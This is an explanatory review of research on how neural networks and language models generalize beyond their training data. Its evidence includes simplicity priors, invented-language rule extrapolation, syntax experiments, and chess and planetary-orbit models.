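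The formula also implies that more data can remove a shortcut only if another rule fits the training source better. If two rules fit it equally well, D is the same for both and N doesn't affect the choice between them. With enough data, training favours the shape of the digit over a colour that matches the answer 90% of the time. But a top-left pixel that is red in every photograph never causes a mistake in training, so more photographs from that source won't make training less likely to favour the XOR rule.

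### Simple in which language?

Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is needlessly complicated by imagining people who grow up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen means blue until 2030 and green thereafter. They would find "green" complicated, because they would have to define it as grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter. Aaronson and colleagues make the same point about the classifier. Someone could set up a network in which x XOR y is easy to express and x is hard, and it would learn the XOR rule from the same photographs.

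Program lengths also depend on the programming language, but only to a limited extent. A translator from one general-purpose language to another is a program of some fixed length, so changing the language changes every K by no more than a constant. That constant hardly matters in ordinary prediction, where evidence keeps accumulating, but it can decide the answer for a novel prompt. Another language could easily reverse the 10-bit difference between the two continuations of "abaa", and no training document would restore it.

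Yang and colleagues make the language an explicit choice. They allow any assignment of lengths to rules that doesn't make too many rules short. The length could be the number of parameters in a model, for example, or the size of its weights. Choosing a network design also means choosing a language, because rules the network can't express are excluded by giving them infinite length.

Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that no single ordering of hypotheses from simple to complex is the best guide for every subject. Neural networks trained in the usual way tend to find smooth functions, whose output doesn't jump when the input changes a little. This suits photographs, in which neighbouring pixels mostly have similar brightness. Tables of data lack that structure, and neural networks do worse on them than methods based on decision trees.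 Batterman and Woodward conclude that a preference for simplicity is useful when it encodes facts about the subject. For example, "emeralds are green" is a good bet because we know that stones don't change colour on set dates.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) finds a related gap in explanations of why large networks predict held-out data so well. In classical learning theory, simplicity is a property of a whole class of models, and a proof connects it to good predictions. The newer explanations appeal instead to a preference for simpler models among the many that fit the training data perfectly. The paper argues that people who call both ideas Occam's razor overlook this change in meaning, and that the classical proof does not apply to the newer explanations.

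### What trained networks favour

There is evidence that the inductive bias of language models is related to short descriptions. Without that link, the theory would be of little use for them. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* cites Goldblum and colleagues (2023), who found that language models are biased towards low complexity even before training, when their weights are random. It adds that a Transformer trained on aⁿbⁿ learned the simpler of the language's two rules first. Marty and colleagues cite *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard and colleagues, 2025) among the studies that link this bias to finding real patterns instead of memorizing examples.

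Random networks are biased towards rules that need only a few of their weights. The other weights can take almost any value, so a large share of all possible settings compute such a rule, while very few compute one that needs every weight to be exactly right. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) similarly argues that trying random weights until a network fits the data is more likely to produce a network equivalent to a narrow one.

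Training may add a bias toward functions that short programs can compute. Developers often penalize large weights, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that this is close to penalizing long programs in looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, when the weights have limited precision. If the shortest program for a function has length K, the smallest total size of the weights that can compute it grows like K divided by the logarithm of K. However, training may not find the smallest weights. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* raises a similar concern about a related result for another network design, noting that it is unclear whether practical training methods minimize the relevant quantity.

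#### The old bird names

Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples, provides the best illustration for a large model already trained on much of the web. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each example asked for the name of a bird and gave one of 208 outdated American names from John James Audubon's *The Birds of America* (1838) as the answer. After this training, the model took on a broad 19th-century persona, even when the questions had nothing to do with birds.

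At least three hypotheses fit the 208 examples:

- Give these particular names when someone asks for a bird.
- Answer as a 19th-century writer would when someone asks for a bird, and normally otherwise.
- Answer as a 19th-century writer would, whatever the question.

For an untrained network, the list of names would probably be by far the shortest hypothesis to describe, since the others require knowing how people wrote in the 19th century. GPT-4.1 already had that knowledge from its earlier training, and applying it may take much less change than memorizing 208 separate names. Marty and colleagues argue more generally that the length of a description depends on the learner, and that pretraining shortens the descriptions of some complicated rules.

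This explains why the list could lose, but not why the persona spread beyond birds. Aaronson and colleagues' idea of sparsity helps explain the spread. To behave normally on other subjects, the model has to check what the question is about. The broad rule doesn't require that check, so it depends on one fewer feature. A person would probably find the narrow rule more natural because we know, though the training examples didn't show it, that someone who wants old bird names doesn't usually want old opinions about medicine.

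The result suggests that the broad persona was the simplest hypothesis for GPT-4.1, but doesn't prove it. Nobody measured the description lengths beforehand, and calling a hypothesis the simplest because it won would be circular. The effect also varies between models. Betley and colleagues found it much weaker in models with downloadable weights. When Clarke and colleagues trained two small models of this type, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it, on 600 examples with old bird names, at most 10% of the models' answers to general questions showed the persona. If simplicity is the right explanation, the same rule must be simpler for some models than for others. GPT-4.1 had gone through post-training before the experiment, so the result is not direct evidence about base models.

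Other training data has had effects like that of the bird names. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned a model on 200 dry economics questions whose answers leaned either left or right. The model then expressed left-wing or right-wing views on subjects far from economics. Examples about music, such as a preference for country music, had a similar effect. In the text these models learn from, a person's taste in music and views on tax often go together, so one political leaning is a short description of all 200 answers and also implies views on nearly everything else.

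## Do small models keep one rule when a prompt breaks another?

Nobody can list everything GPT-4.1 was trained on before it learned the old bird names, or every hypothesis that fits the 208 examples. Researchers who want more control invent a language and generate all the training documents from its rules, so they know which prompts the rules could never produce. They also use networks small enough to train many times, so they can check whether two runs on the same data lead to the same hypothesis.

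### Six invented languages

*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* uses six such languages. Every document in them obeys two rules, so the training data contain no document that obeys only one. Each test prompt breaks one rule in a way that no completion can fix, but a model can still complete the prompt so that it satisfies the other rule. The paper calls this rule extrapolation.

The researchers trained five kinds of network on these languages, with five random seeds each: the Transformer; the LSTM, an older recurrent design that reads one token at a time and updates a memory of fixed size; the xLSTM, which extends the LSTM; Mamba, a newer sequential design; and a simple linear model. They generated each completion by taking the model's most probable token at each step. The table gives the average share of novel prompts for which the completed string kept the remaining rule. "Chance" is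 the score from picking every token uniformly at random.

| Language (example) | Rule the prompt breaks | Rule it can still keep | Chance | LSTM | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| b, then any letters (baba) | starts with b | even number of a's | 50.0% | 86.2% | 44.5% |
| bⁿa²ᵐ (bbaaaa) | b's before a's | even number of a's | 50.0% | 100% | 6.7% |
| aⁿbⁿ (aabb) | a's before b's | as many a's as b's | 15.4% | 37.6% | 65.7% |
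| Nested brackets, ([]) | round brackets pair and nest | square brackets pair and nest | 12.7% | 54.3% | 98.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ (aabbcc) | a's, then b's, then c's | equal numbers of all three | 0.3% | 6.8% | 18.7% |
| Paired brackets, ([)] | round brackets pair | square brackets pair | 12.7% | 100% | 98.0% |

The prompt "bbaab" breaks the order rule of aⁿbⁿ because it has a's after b's, and no completion can repair that. But it has three b's and two a's, so one more a would make the counts equal. A model that writes "a" and stops has kept the equal-count rule, while one that stops immediately has not. If the model writes "aba", the counts are equal at four each, but the completion itself has an a after a b. A separate check tested whether the completion on its own respected the order. Every kind of network passed it on every aⁿbⁿ prompt, but an empty completion also passes, which weakens the result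 as evidence that the networks kept the order rule.

The linear model never learned aⁿbⁿ and ended every document immediately, yet it scored 27.5% on the equal-count rule because 69 of the 251 eight-letter strings that cannot begin a document already contain four a's and four b's. This score is a better baseline than the chance score of 15.4%. Mamba's 29.6% is barely above it and the LSTM's 37.6% is only moderately better, while the Transformer's 65.7% is far too high to come from stopping early.

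### Why the Transformer fails at even and odd

The Transformer did worst on the two languages that look simplest. Both require tracking parity, which is whether the number of a's so far is even or odd. An LSTM can do this with one bit of memory that it flips at every a. A Transformer takes weighted averages over the string so far, and one extra a among a hundred hardly changes an average, even though it should reverse the answer. Making the Transformer larger did not meaningfully help.

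On bⁿa²ᵐ, the Transformer's 6.7% is weak evidence about extrapolation, because the model had not learned the rule. Even on prompts that can begin a document, only 15.8% of its completions had an even number of a's. Its test loss was nevertheless 0.039, against 0.037 for the LSTM, which was perfect on both kinds of prompt. Parity has little effect on the loss because it matters mainly for when to stop. A model that ignored parity would give the end marker half the probability it should have at the right moment, which adds about 0.69 nats once in a document of up to 256 letters.

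In the other parity language, the Transformer averages 44.5%, with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points across the five seeds. That is close to the widest spread possible, so some runs must have kept the rule nearly always and others almost never.

These scores are generous because the researchers reported each run's highest accuracy at any point in training. This may partly explain why the Transformer scored 65.7% on aⁿbⁿ here but 43.7% in Reizinger and colleagues' earlier test. The evaluation also left out completions without an end marker. The ranking depends on how the program picks tokens. When it drew them at random according to the model's probabilities, the LSTM appeared to do best overall.

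In a pilot study, 14 people saw three example strings from aⁿbⁿ and completed prompts such as "abaa". They made the numbers of a's and b's equal 41.5% of the time, and the letters they added followed the order rule 62.3% of the time. The sample is too small to compare with the networks, but the results suggest that people don't all find the same continuation obvious.

### The easier rule comes first

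The researchers tracked the probability that a Transformer gave to every eight-letter string of a's and b's during training on aⁿbⁿ. At the start, the probability was spread roughly evenly over all 256 strings. Then it moved to the nine strings in which all the a's come before all the b's, from "aaaaaaaa" to "bbbbbbbb". Later, it concentrated on "aaaabbbb", the one string that obeys both rules.

The paper attributes this order to simplicity. To follow the ordering rule, a model only has to remember whether b has occurred, while the equal-count rule requires it to count. An ideal predictor that gives shorter hypotheses more weight would also move from the simple rule to the full language as data accumulated. This comparison is informal because nobody calculated the length of either rule. The plot also shows only a single run. An LSTM went through the same stages, but Mamba favoured correctly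 ordered strings even before training, so its early preference cannot have come from the data.

### Two rules for forming a question

Linguists have studied a similar choice between rules for decades. An English speaker turns "The zebra does chuckle" into a question by moving "does" to the front. The rule could be to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or to move the main clause's auxiliary. These rules give different questions for "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". Moving the first auxiliary gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?"

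Noam Chomsky argued that children must have an innate bias towards the structural rule, because they all learn it despite rarely hearing examples that distinguish it from the other rule. Other linguists dispute how rare these examples are. Researchers can avoid this dispute when they study a neural network by leaving such examples out of its training data.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks to copy a sentence or turn it into a question, depending on a marker at its end. Sentences like the one about dancing zebras appeared in training only as copying examples, and the test prompts gave them the question marker. These prompts are grammatical English, unlike the prompt in the "bbaab" test, which breaks a rule of its language, but they still have probability zero under the training source. Two rules that gave the same result for every training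 question give different results for these prompts.

McCoy and colleagues trained several recurrent network designs 100 times each and used the first word of the question to tell which verb had moved. The results depended on details with no obvious connection to grammar. One LSTM chose the main verb's auxiliary 5% of the time, while the GRU, a closely related design, chose it 78% of the time. For another design, the figure ranged from 17% to 90% depending only on the random seed.

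A second task showed that even the better scores did not come from a general preference for sentence structure. The networks had to put "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense, where the structural rule gives "swims" and agreement with the nearest noun gives "swim". Every network that read the words in sequence nearly always made the verb agree with the nearest noun. Only one network followed the structural rule on both tasks, scoring 99% and 94%. Its connections mirrored the correct grammatical tree of each sentence, and its scores fell to 5% and 7% when the researchers gave it the wrong trees.

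McCoy and colleagues concluded that a network may need built-in grammatical structure to generalize as people do. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that Transformers did not generalize this way either.

That conclusion depended on when the researchers stopped training. They had followed normal practice and stopped once accuracy levelled off on held-out sentences of the familiar kinds. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained for much longer. Their Transformers averaged less than 40% on the novel questions at the usual stopping point, but the average later rose to about 80%, and some runs came close to 100%. Networks of medium depth did best, and very shallow and very deep ones seldom succeeded. Accuracy on familiar sentences stayed level throughout this improvement.

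### What decides between the rules

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found that a Transformer's preference for the structural rule depends on which tokens count towards the loss, so long training alone does not explain it. Earlier experiments had mostly scored networks only on the question they produced, whereas a language model also has to predict every word of the original sentence. Of five training objectives, only language modelling consistently led to the structural rule across five tasks, with an average accuracy of about 75% on English questions. A recurrent network also switched to the structural rule when the researchers trained it as a language model.

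Ahuja and colleagues explain this by description length. "Move the first auxiliary" is the shorter rule if forming questions is the whole task. But a model of complete sentences also has to describe which words can follow which. A grammar built from phrases can describe a noun phrase once and reuse it for subjects and objects, so the total description may be shorter with the structural rule.

The researchers tested this by writing explicit grammars of both kinds for a simple agreement task and calculating which better balanced brevity and fit. Transformers generalized structurally when the phrase-based grammar had the better balance, but not in a case where it had the worse one. This is better evidence than the bird names provide, because the researchers could calculate simplicity without looking at what the network did. It still rests on a few small datasets and on grammars they chose themselves.

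Next-word prediction does not always have this effect. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) used speech addressed to children instead of generated sentences. Training models on next-word prediction before training them on question formation made LSTMs somewhat more likely to follow the structural rule and Transformers less likely.

#### Evidence from sentences that aren't questions

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) traced the preference to sentences in the copying task that have a clause inside the subject, like "that don't dance" in the zebra example. The clause separates the noun from its verb, so to predict the verb, a model has to keep track of a noun several words back, and nearby words are a poor guide.

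Copying such a sentence doesn't show a network how to form a question from it. Yet when Qin and colleagues removed these sentences from the training data, none of 50 runs learned the structural rule for questions. When all the copying examples were of this kind, most runs learned the rule. All the networks scored 100% on held-out examples like those in training.

Mixtures of the two kinds of copying example produced less predictable results. In some runs, accuracy on the novel questions rose and fell throughout training, so the final score depended on when training ended. In the others, it settled at either 100% or 0%, so the same data could produce two models that always disagreed on these prompts.

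The grammatical variety of the sentences also mattered. If the copied sentences had fewer than 5 grammatical structures, the networks memorized them and applied the structural rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably adopted the structural rule.

Ahuja and colleagues found that a single network can contain both the structural rule and the word-order rule. They took a Transformer partway through training, when it answered 30% of the novel questions correctly, and switched off some of its attention heads, the components that pass information between positions. With one set of heads switched off, the remaining subnetwork scored 100% on the novel questions. With a different set off, it scored 0% but was still perfect on familiar sentences. They could still find both subnetworks at the end of training. After they added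 10,000 examples that only the structural rule fits, they could no longer find a subnetwork that followed the word-order rule.

#### A rule that appears only on novel prompts

The same conflict between counting and structure arises with brackets. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 270 small Transformers to say whether a string of brackets was correct. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or failed both tests. A model could therefore succeed by counting alone or by checking the nesting. The novel strings, such as "))((())(", had equal numbers but were not properly nested. These models classify strings rather than predict tokens, but the choice between hypotheses is the same.

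All the models were at least 99% accurate on held-out strings like those in training. On the novel strings, most clustered around either counting or nesting, but a small third group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They could not have been using this rule on ordinary strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the network learned to suppress it on familiar strings but was never trained to do so on unfamiliar ones.

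This group contained only one-layer models trained without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Adding the penalty removed the leftover rule. It also made counting more common in models with one or three layers, and nesting more common in models with two. If the penalty favours simpler rules, then which of these rules is simpler depends on the network's depth.

Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a model would follow by checking for attention heads that, on ordinary strings, picked out the positions where the nesting had gone wrong. Models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the novel strings. Some of these heads turned out to work against that rule, so their presence helped predict a model's behavior even when they did not cause it.

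#### Changing the network or the language

Designers can also shift the preference directly. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) added a stack to several kinds of network. A stack is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits phrases inside phrases. Some of these networks clearly favored the structural rule, even without grammatical trees to learn from. One wrote the whole question correctly in 32% of the novel cases, while earlier networks typically got none right.

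All these experiments, except the one on speech to children, use tiny vocabularies and generated sentences. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) used Wikipedia text instead. They trained models built like the smallest GPT-2 on one language and then on English. They removed sentences from the English text that show verbs agreeing with the subject instead of the nearest noun. The text in the first language either contained such sentences or did not.

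Evidence from the first language carried over only weakly. When that language was also English, accuracy on agreement rose from 56.0% to 61.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The gain was 1.7 percentage points with German and 0.5 with Japanese. The transfer failed when the first English corpus had a separate set of tokens, so that the two corpora had the same grammar but no tokens in common. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, sentences for copying could influence how a network formed questions, but both tasks used the same 72-token vocabulary.

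### Facts in unfamiliar surroundings

Variety in the training data affects how a model handles facts as well as grammar. *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) used an artificial corpus in which each document combines a fact with a template. A fact is a fixed pair of tokens, like a country and its capital. A template supplies the filler around the pair and fixes the positions of its two tokens. There were 100 facts and ten templates, and the researchers varied how many templates each fact appeared in during training. At test time, they gave the model the first half of a document that put a fact in a template it had never appeared in, and the model wrote the rest. These combinations have zero probability under the training distribution, although the model has seen each fact and each template before.

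Each fact and each template occurred about equally often in every version of the corpus, so only the combinations differed. The models always learned the combinations in the training data perfectly. What happened with new ones depended on how the templates varied:

- If the templates had different filler but the same positions for the fact, the models recalled facts in new templates even when each fact had appeared in only one. The quality of the filler suffered instead.
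- If the filler followed the same statistics everywhere but the positions varied, models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates failed to recall it in a new one, and longer training did not help.
- If both varied, low diversity damaged both the facts and the filler.

After about 3,000 training steps, models trained with intermediate diversity recalled the most facts in new templates, because those with the highest diversity had not yet fully learned the combinations in the training data. By 16,000 steps, the high-diversity models had caught up. Diversity also increases the storage that memorizing requires. A network that stored every combination separately would need 100 entries if each fact appeared in one template and 900 if it appeared in nine.

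The general solution, which keeps facts and templates apart, fits the training data perfectly at every level of diversity. Behnia and colleagues therefore describe the failures as a problem of optimization, in which training on the less varied data does not reach that solution. To test this, they took a network trained with each fact in nine templates and froze all of it except the last layer, which turns the internal representation into token scores. They then retrained that layer from scratch on data with each fact in only one template, and the network handled new combinations perfectly. When they let the rest of the network change too, while training on the same data, its performance on new combinations fell.

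## Do models of chess and planetary orbits carry the rules into new situations?

Chess and planetary motion are far more complex than strings of a's and b's, but people know their rules exactly, so researchers can check what a model does in situations its training data could not contain. Two studies from 2025 seem to conflict. In one, a chess model kept making legal moves on boards unlike any in its training data. In the other, a model that predicted orbits almost perfectly produced absurd formulas for gravity.

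### Legal moves on strange boards

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a Transformer with about 270 million parameters to choose chess moves. Its input is a line of text that lists each piece's position, whose turn it is and which special moves are still available. It outputs a probability for each of 1,968 moves, such as "e2e4" for moving from square e2 to e4. The training data were about 525 million positions from games on the website Lichess, each with the move that the chess program Stockfish rated best.

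The model can choose any of 1,968 moves, legal or not. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a random choice would be legal about 1.5% of the time.

A pawn that reaches the far side of the board can become another piece, so a player may end up with three queens, or with two bishops on squares of the same colour. The researchers removed all such positions, about 2.5 million, from the training data, so these positions had zero probability under the training distribution. They then tested the model on these positions and on stranger ones.

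| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Other positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Other positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions (shuffled back rows) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
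| 3–15 white knights and 2–4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

This is rule extrapolation, as in the artificial languages. A third queen breaks a regularity that held throughout training, and the model still moves its pieces correctly. All four of its illegal moves in the unusual puzzles involved a pinned piece, which cannot move without exposing its own king to capture. It avoided that mistake in the other 338 puzzles with a pinned piece.

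The model's rate of agreement with Stockfish fell much further than its rate of legal moves. But a player with three queens usually has many winning moves, so a move that differs from Stockfish's may still be good. On the boards crowded with knights, the model's move was among Stockfish's ten best only 13.8% of the time.

The score for Chess960 starting positions is less impressive than it looks, because the pawns stand on their usual squares and every pawn move is legal at the start, however the other pieces are arranged. According to the researchers' count of opening moves, the model moved a pawn in 851 of the 959 positions and made a legal knight move in 74. The other 34 moves were illegal, so almost a third of the model's non-pawn moves broke the rules.

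#### Whole games

In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the model came third of six at standard chess and fifth at Chess960, which shuffles the starting position. The model chooses its move without searching, whereas Stockfish uses the rules to search through possible continuations, which works equally well from a shuffled start.

On Lichess, where the model played both people and programs, its rating was about the same for Chess960 (1571) as for fast standard games (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorized openings, and so lose some strength in Chess960 too. But the two ratings are hard to compare because the model's opponents were much stronger on average in Chess960 (2041) than in the fast standard games (1572), and it lost 63% of its Chess960 games.

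The model did worst at Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. Its moves were legal 94.7% of the time as White and 97.2% as Black, but it finished last in the tournament, winning 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. Capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too, so the wins as Black don't show that the model had adapted to the new goal.

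Mészáros and colleagues also tracked the model's move probabilities on one puzzle board during training. At first, the model gave roughly equal probability to moves from every square. It then shifted almost all the probability to moves of its own pieces, and only later favoured the correct knight. This resembles the Transformer that learned the order of a's and b's before it learned to count them. "Move your own pieces" is an easy rule to learn first because it holds in every training example and depends only on a piece's colour. The researchers see a sign of "emergent compositional understanding", but one board is weak evidence for that.

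### When the input is only a list of moves

Chess models do much worse in unusual games if they have to work out the position for themselves. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 Transformers on games written as lists of moves. The best one made legal moves 99.98% of the time in test games.

The researchers then had each model play Black against a program that always chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. One of the most robust models had learned by ordinary next-token prediction from 16 million human games. This model made an illegal move in just under 39% of games that started with ten moves from the training data, and in 86% of games that started with 30 random legal moves by each side. Against an opponent that moved at random, it made an illegal move in 11% of games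 after the familiar openings and 50% after the random ones.

These are rates per game, so they don't compare directly with the rates per move in the table above. But they show that a model can play almost only legal moves in ordinary games without doing so in unusual ones. Many of the models also became extremely unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, although the rules don't change at that point.

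### A test based on learning something new

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which made their positions predictable. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the Sun and each planet:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Besides predicting positions, we can use Newton's law to calculate other things, such as how strongly the Sun pulls on a planet.

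Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a 109-million-parameter Transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, dividing each axis into 7,000 bins to turn positions into tokens. On new solar systems generated the same way, the model's mean squared error one step ahead was about 1/6,000 of the error from repeating the planet's last position.

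They then applied what they call an inductive bias probe, which examines how a model generalizes when it learns a new task from a few examples. The probe has four steps:

1. Choose a theory of the domain that assigns a state to every input. For orbits, Newton's theory gives the relative positions, relative velocities and masses.
2. Invent many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state. For orbits, there were 100 datasets with 100 examples each.
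3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
4. Compare the copies' answers on other inputs. If the model generalizes by state, inputs in similar states should get similar answers.

In one of their simpler domains, a walker starts at the first of five positions in a row and steps left, steps right or stays put. The sequences "right, right" and "right, right, right, left" both end at the third position. Suppose a dataset labels the third position 1 and includes only the first sequence. A copy that has learned to generalize by position will also give 1 after the second sequence. The researchers assign the labels at random, so no label is inherently correct and the probe measures only how consistent the answers are.

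The probe found little evidence of Newton's theory in the orbit model. The fine-tuned copies gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and their answers differed when the states were very similar.

#### The force law

The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict the force itself. They first used our own solar system, supplying the true force for 1% of the positions, and the model's predictions for the rest were poor. They then used about 9,000 simulated systems, each with a star and one planet, and ran a program that searches for a short formula to fit a model's predictions. For five different samples of solar systems, it returned five different formulas, none of them like Newton's. One was

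F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't depend on distance at all. For comparison, the researchers used a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted the force from the two most similar training examples. The same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But the five formulas describe a single fine-tuned model, so they may differ only because no short formula fits the model's predictions.

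They also gave three post-trained models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 450 positions of a planet and ten true force values, without mentioning that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining positions were poor, and the fitted formulas again did not match Newton's law. The models' training text certainly contained that law, so they probably failed to recognize that it applied.

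### Why the verdicts differ

The chess model's input contains everything it needs to find a legal move, and every training answer is a legal move. Whether a bishop can move to a certain square depends mostly on the bishop, that square and the squares between them, so an extra queen elsewhere usually makes no difference. The features that matter stay the same, much as in Aaronson and colleagues' theorem about sparse rules.

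The orbit data doesn't include forces, and the model doesn't need them to predict positions. The researchers generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. A model that fits ellipses could therefore reproduce the training orbits perfectly. The loss is the same for Newton's hypothesis and Kepler's when both predict the same positions.

The type of test matters too. Vafa and colleagues trained models on lists of moves from the board game Othello and gave them both kinds of test. The table includes their results for the walker with five positions. Scores in the two right-hand columns range from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one.

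| Model | Top prediction is legal | Same state, same answer | Different states, different answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, walker | 100% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, walker | 100% | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, Othello | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without pretraining, Othello | – | 0.71 | 0.84 |

A Transformer that almost always picked a legal Othello move thus scored no better on the probe than one with no previous training. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that a similar model also gives illegal moves little total probability, at most about 7% near the end of the game. The chess model that Mészáros and colleagues trained might also have scored badly if they had applied the probe to it.

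Vafa and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to next-move training, which favoured whatever was useful for predicting the next move. Two different Othello boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and the fine-tuned copies were more likely to confuse such boards than boards with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned models to draw the whole board, the boards they drew were often wrong but still allowed the correct next moves.

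Even so, the models had learned something about the rest of the board. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned Transformers to tell which player had more discs. The one already trained on Othello moves scored 95.6%, and the one without that training scored 75.4%. The earlier training helped a lot on this task, which depends on the whole board, but the probe's scores didn't show that benefit.

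### Objections to the probe

The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so it is unfair to expect a model to work out the force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two true force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. Because the masses stay the same throughout an orbit, the force at other points differs from those values only because of distance. They also trained a new model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses. In the formula for its predictions, the force fell exponentially with distance instead of with the inverse square of the distance.

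Fine-tuning may also destroy the knowledge that the probe is supposed to detect. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the pretrained model unchanged. They fitted a linear formula that converts the model's internal numbers into a force. On solar systems outside the training range, its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear formula applied directly to the positions. When they fine-tuned the whole model to predict force, the correlation fell to 0.05, and the model's internal numbers carried less information about speed and distance.

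Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, saying that every star had the same mass. This is true of the test on our solar system, which has only one star, but Vafa and colleagues say they drew the 9,000 simulated systems from a wide range of star masses. Their checks on Othello also suggest that damage from fine-tuning is not the whole explanation. The Transformer's two scores were 0.78 and 0.59 after 10 steps of fine-tuning, and 0.71 and 0.63 after 500.

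The linear formula also has a weakness, because it may find information that the model doesn't use. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a linear formula can tell with about 99% accuracy whether each Othello square is empty, the player's own or the opponent's. Balogh and Jelasity read the board out of their chess models in a similar way, and had an opponent choose moves that made this reading as inaccurate as possible. When the model trained on 16 million human games then played illegal moves, only 19% of them were legal on the board as the formula read it. The model played the other 81% even though it contained the information needed to reject them.

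Both results about orbits can therefore be true. The pretrained model contains a rough version of the force, with an average error of about 25%, but fine-tuning on a few examples does not lead the model to use it. The fine-tuning result is more useful for predicting how a model will generalize to a new task.

#### Kepler or Newton?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the model's design. The model divides space into 7,000 bins per axis, and neighbouring bins start training with unrelated embeddings, so it has to learn which bins are close together. It learned this only roughly, so a circular orbit looked like a blurred cloud in its embeddings. Without an accurate measure of distance, the model could not apply Newton's law of gravitation, which depends on the distance between bodies.

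The researchers then trained Transformers on exact coordinates instead of tokens, adding some noise to make the predictions more stable. What these models learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, a linear formula could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from the model's internal numbers (R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but the force less accurately (about 0.9). With only two positions, R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

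A short calculation explains the result for two positions. If **r**(t) is the planet's position relative to the Sun, M is the Sun's mass and Δt is a short time step, then

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) − GM Δt² **r**(t)/|**r**(t)|³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the effect of the Sun's pull. A model that sees only two positions has too little information to fit an ellipse directly, so it needs something equivalent to the force. A model that sees 100 positions can fit the ellipse. It predicted orbits more accurately because noise in any one position matters less, so a developer choosing by prediction error would have picked Kepler's version.

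Liu and colleagues made the task easier by giving every orbit the same value of GM, the gravitational constant times the star's mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data the star's mass varied, and a model would need at least three positions to estimate it. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear formulas to detect the force, which doesn't show whether their Newtonian model would use the force when fine-tuned on a new task.

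## Do unfamiliar inputs push a model back to a default answer?

The networks described so far applied a learned rule to novel situations, whether or not it was the right one. But a network might also get so little from an unfamiliar input that it answers almost as if it had not seen it. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) propose that this is common. They hypothesize that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's outputs approach the best guess possible without looking at the input.

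### The best blind guess

Kang and colleagues call this guess the optimal constant solution. It is the output that gives the lowest average loss on the N training examples if the network has to give the same output every time:

f* = the f that minimizes (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

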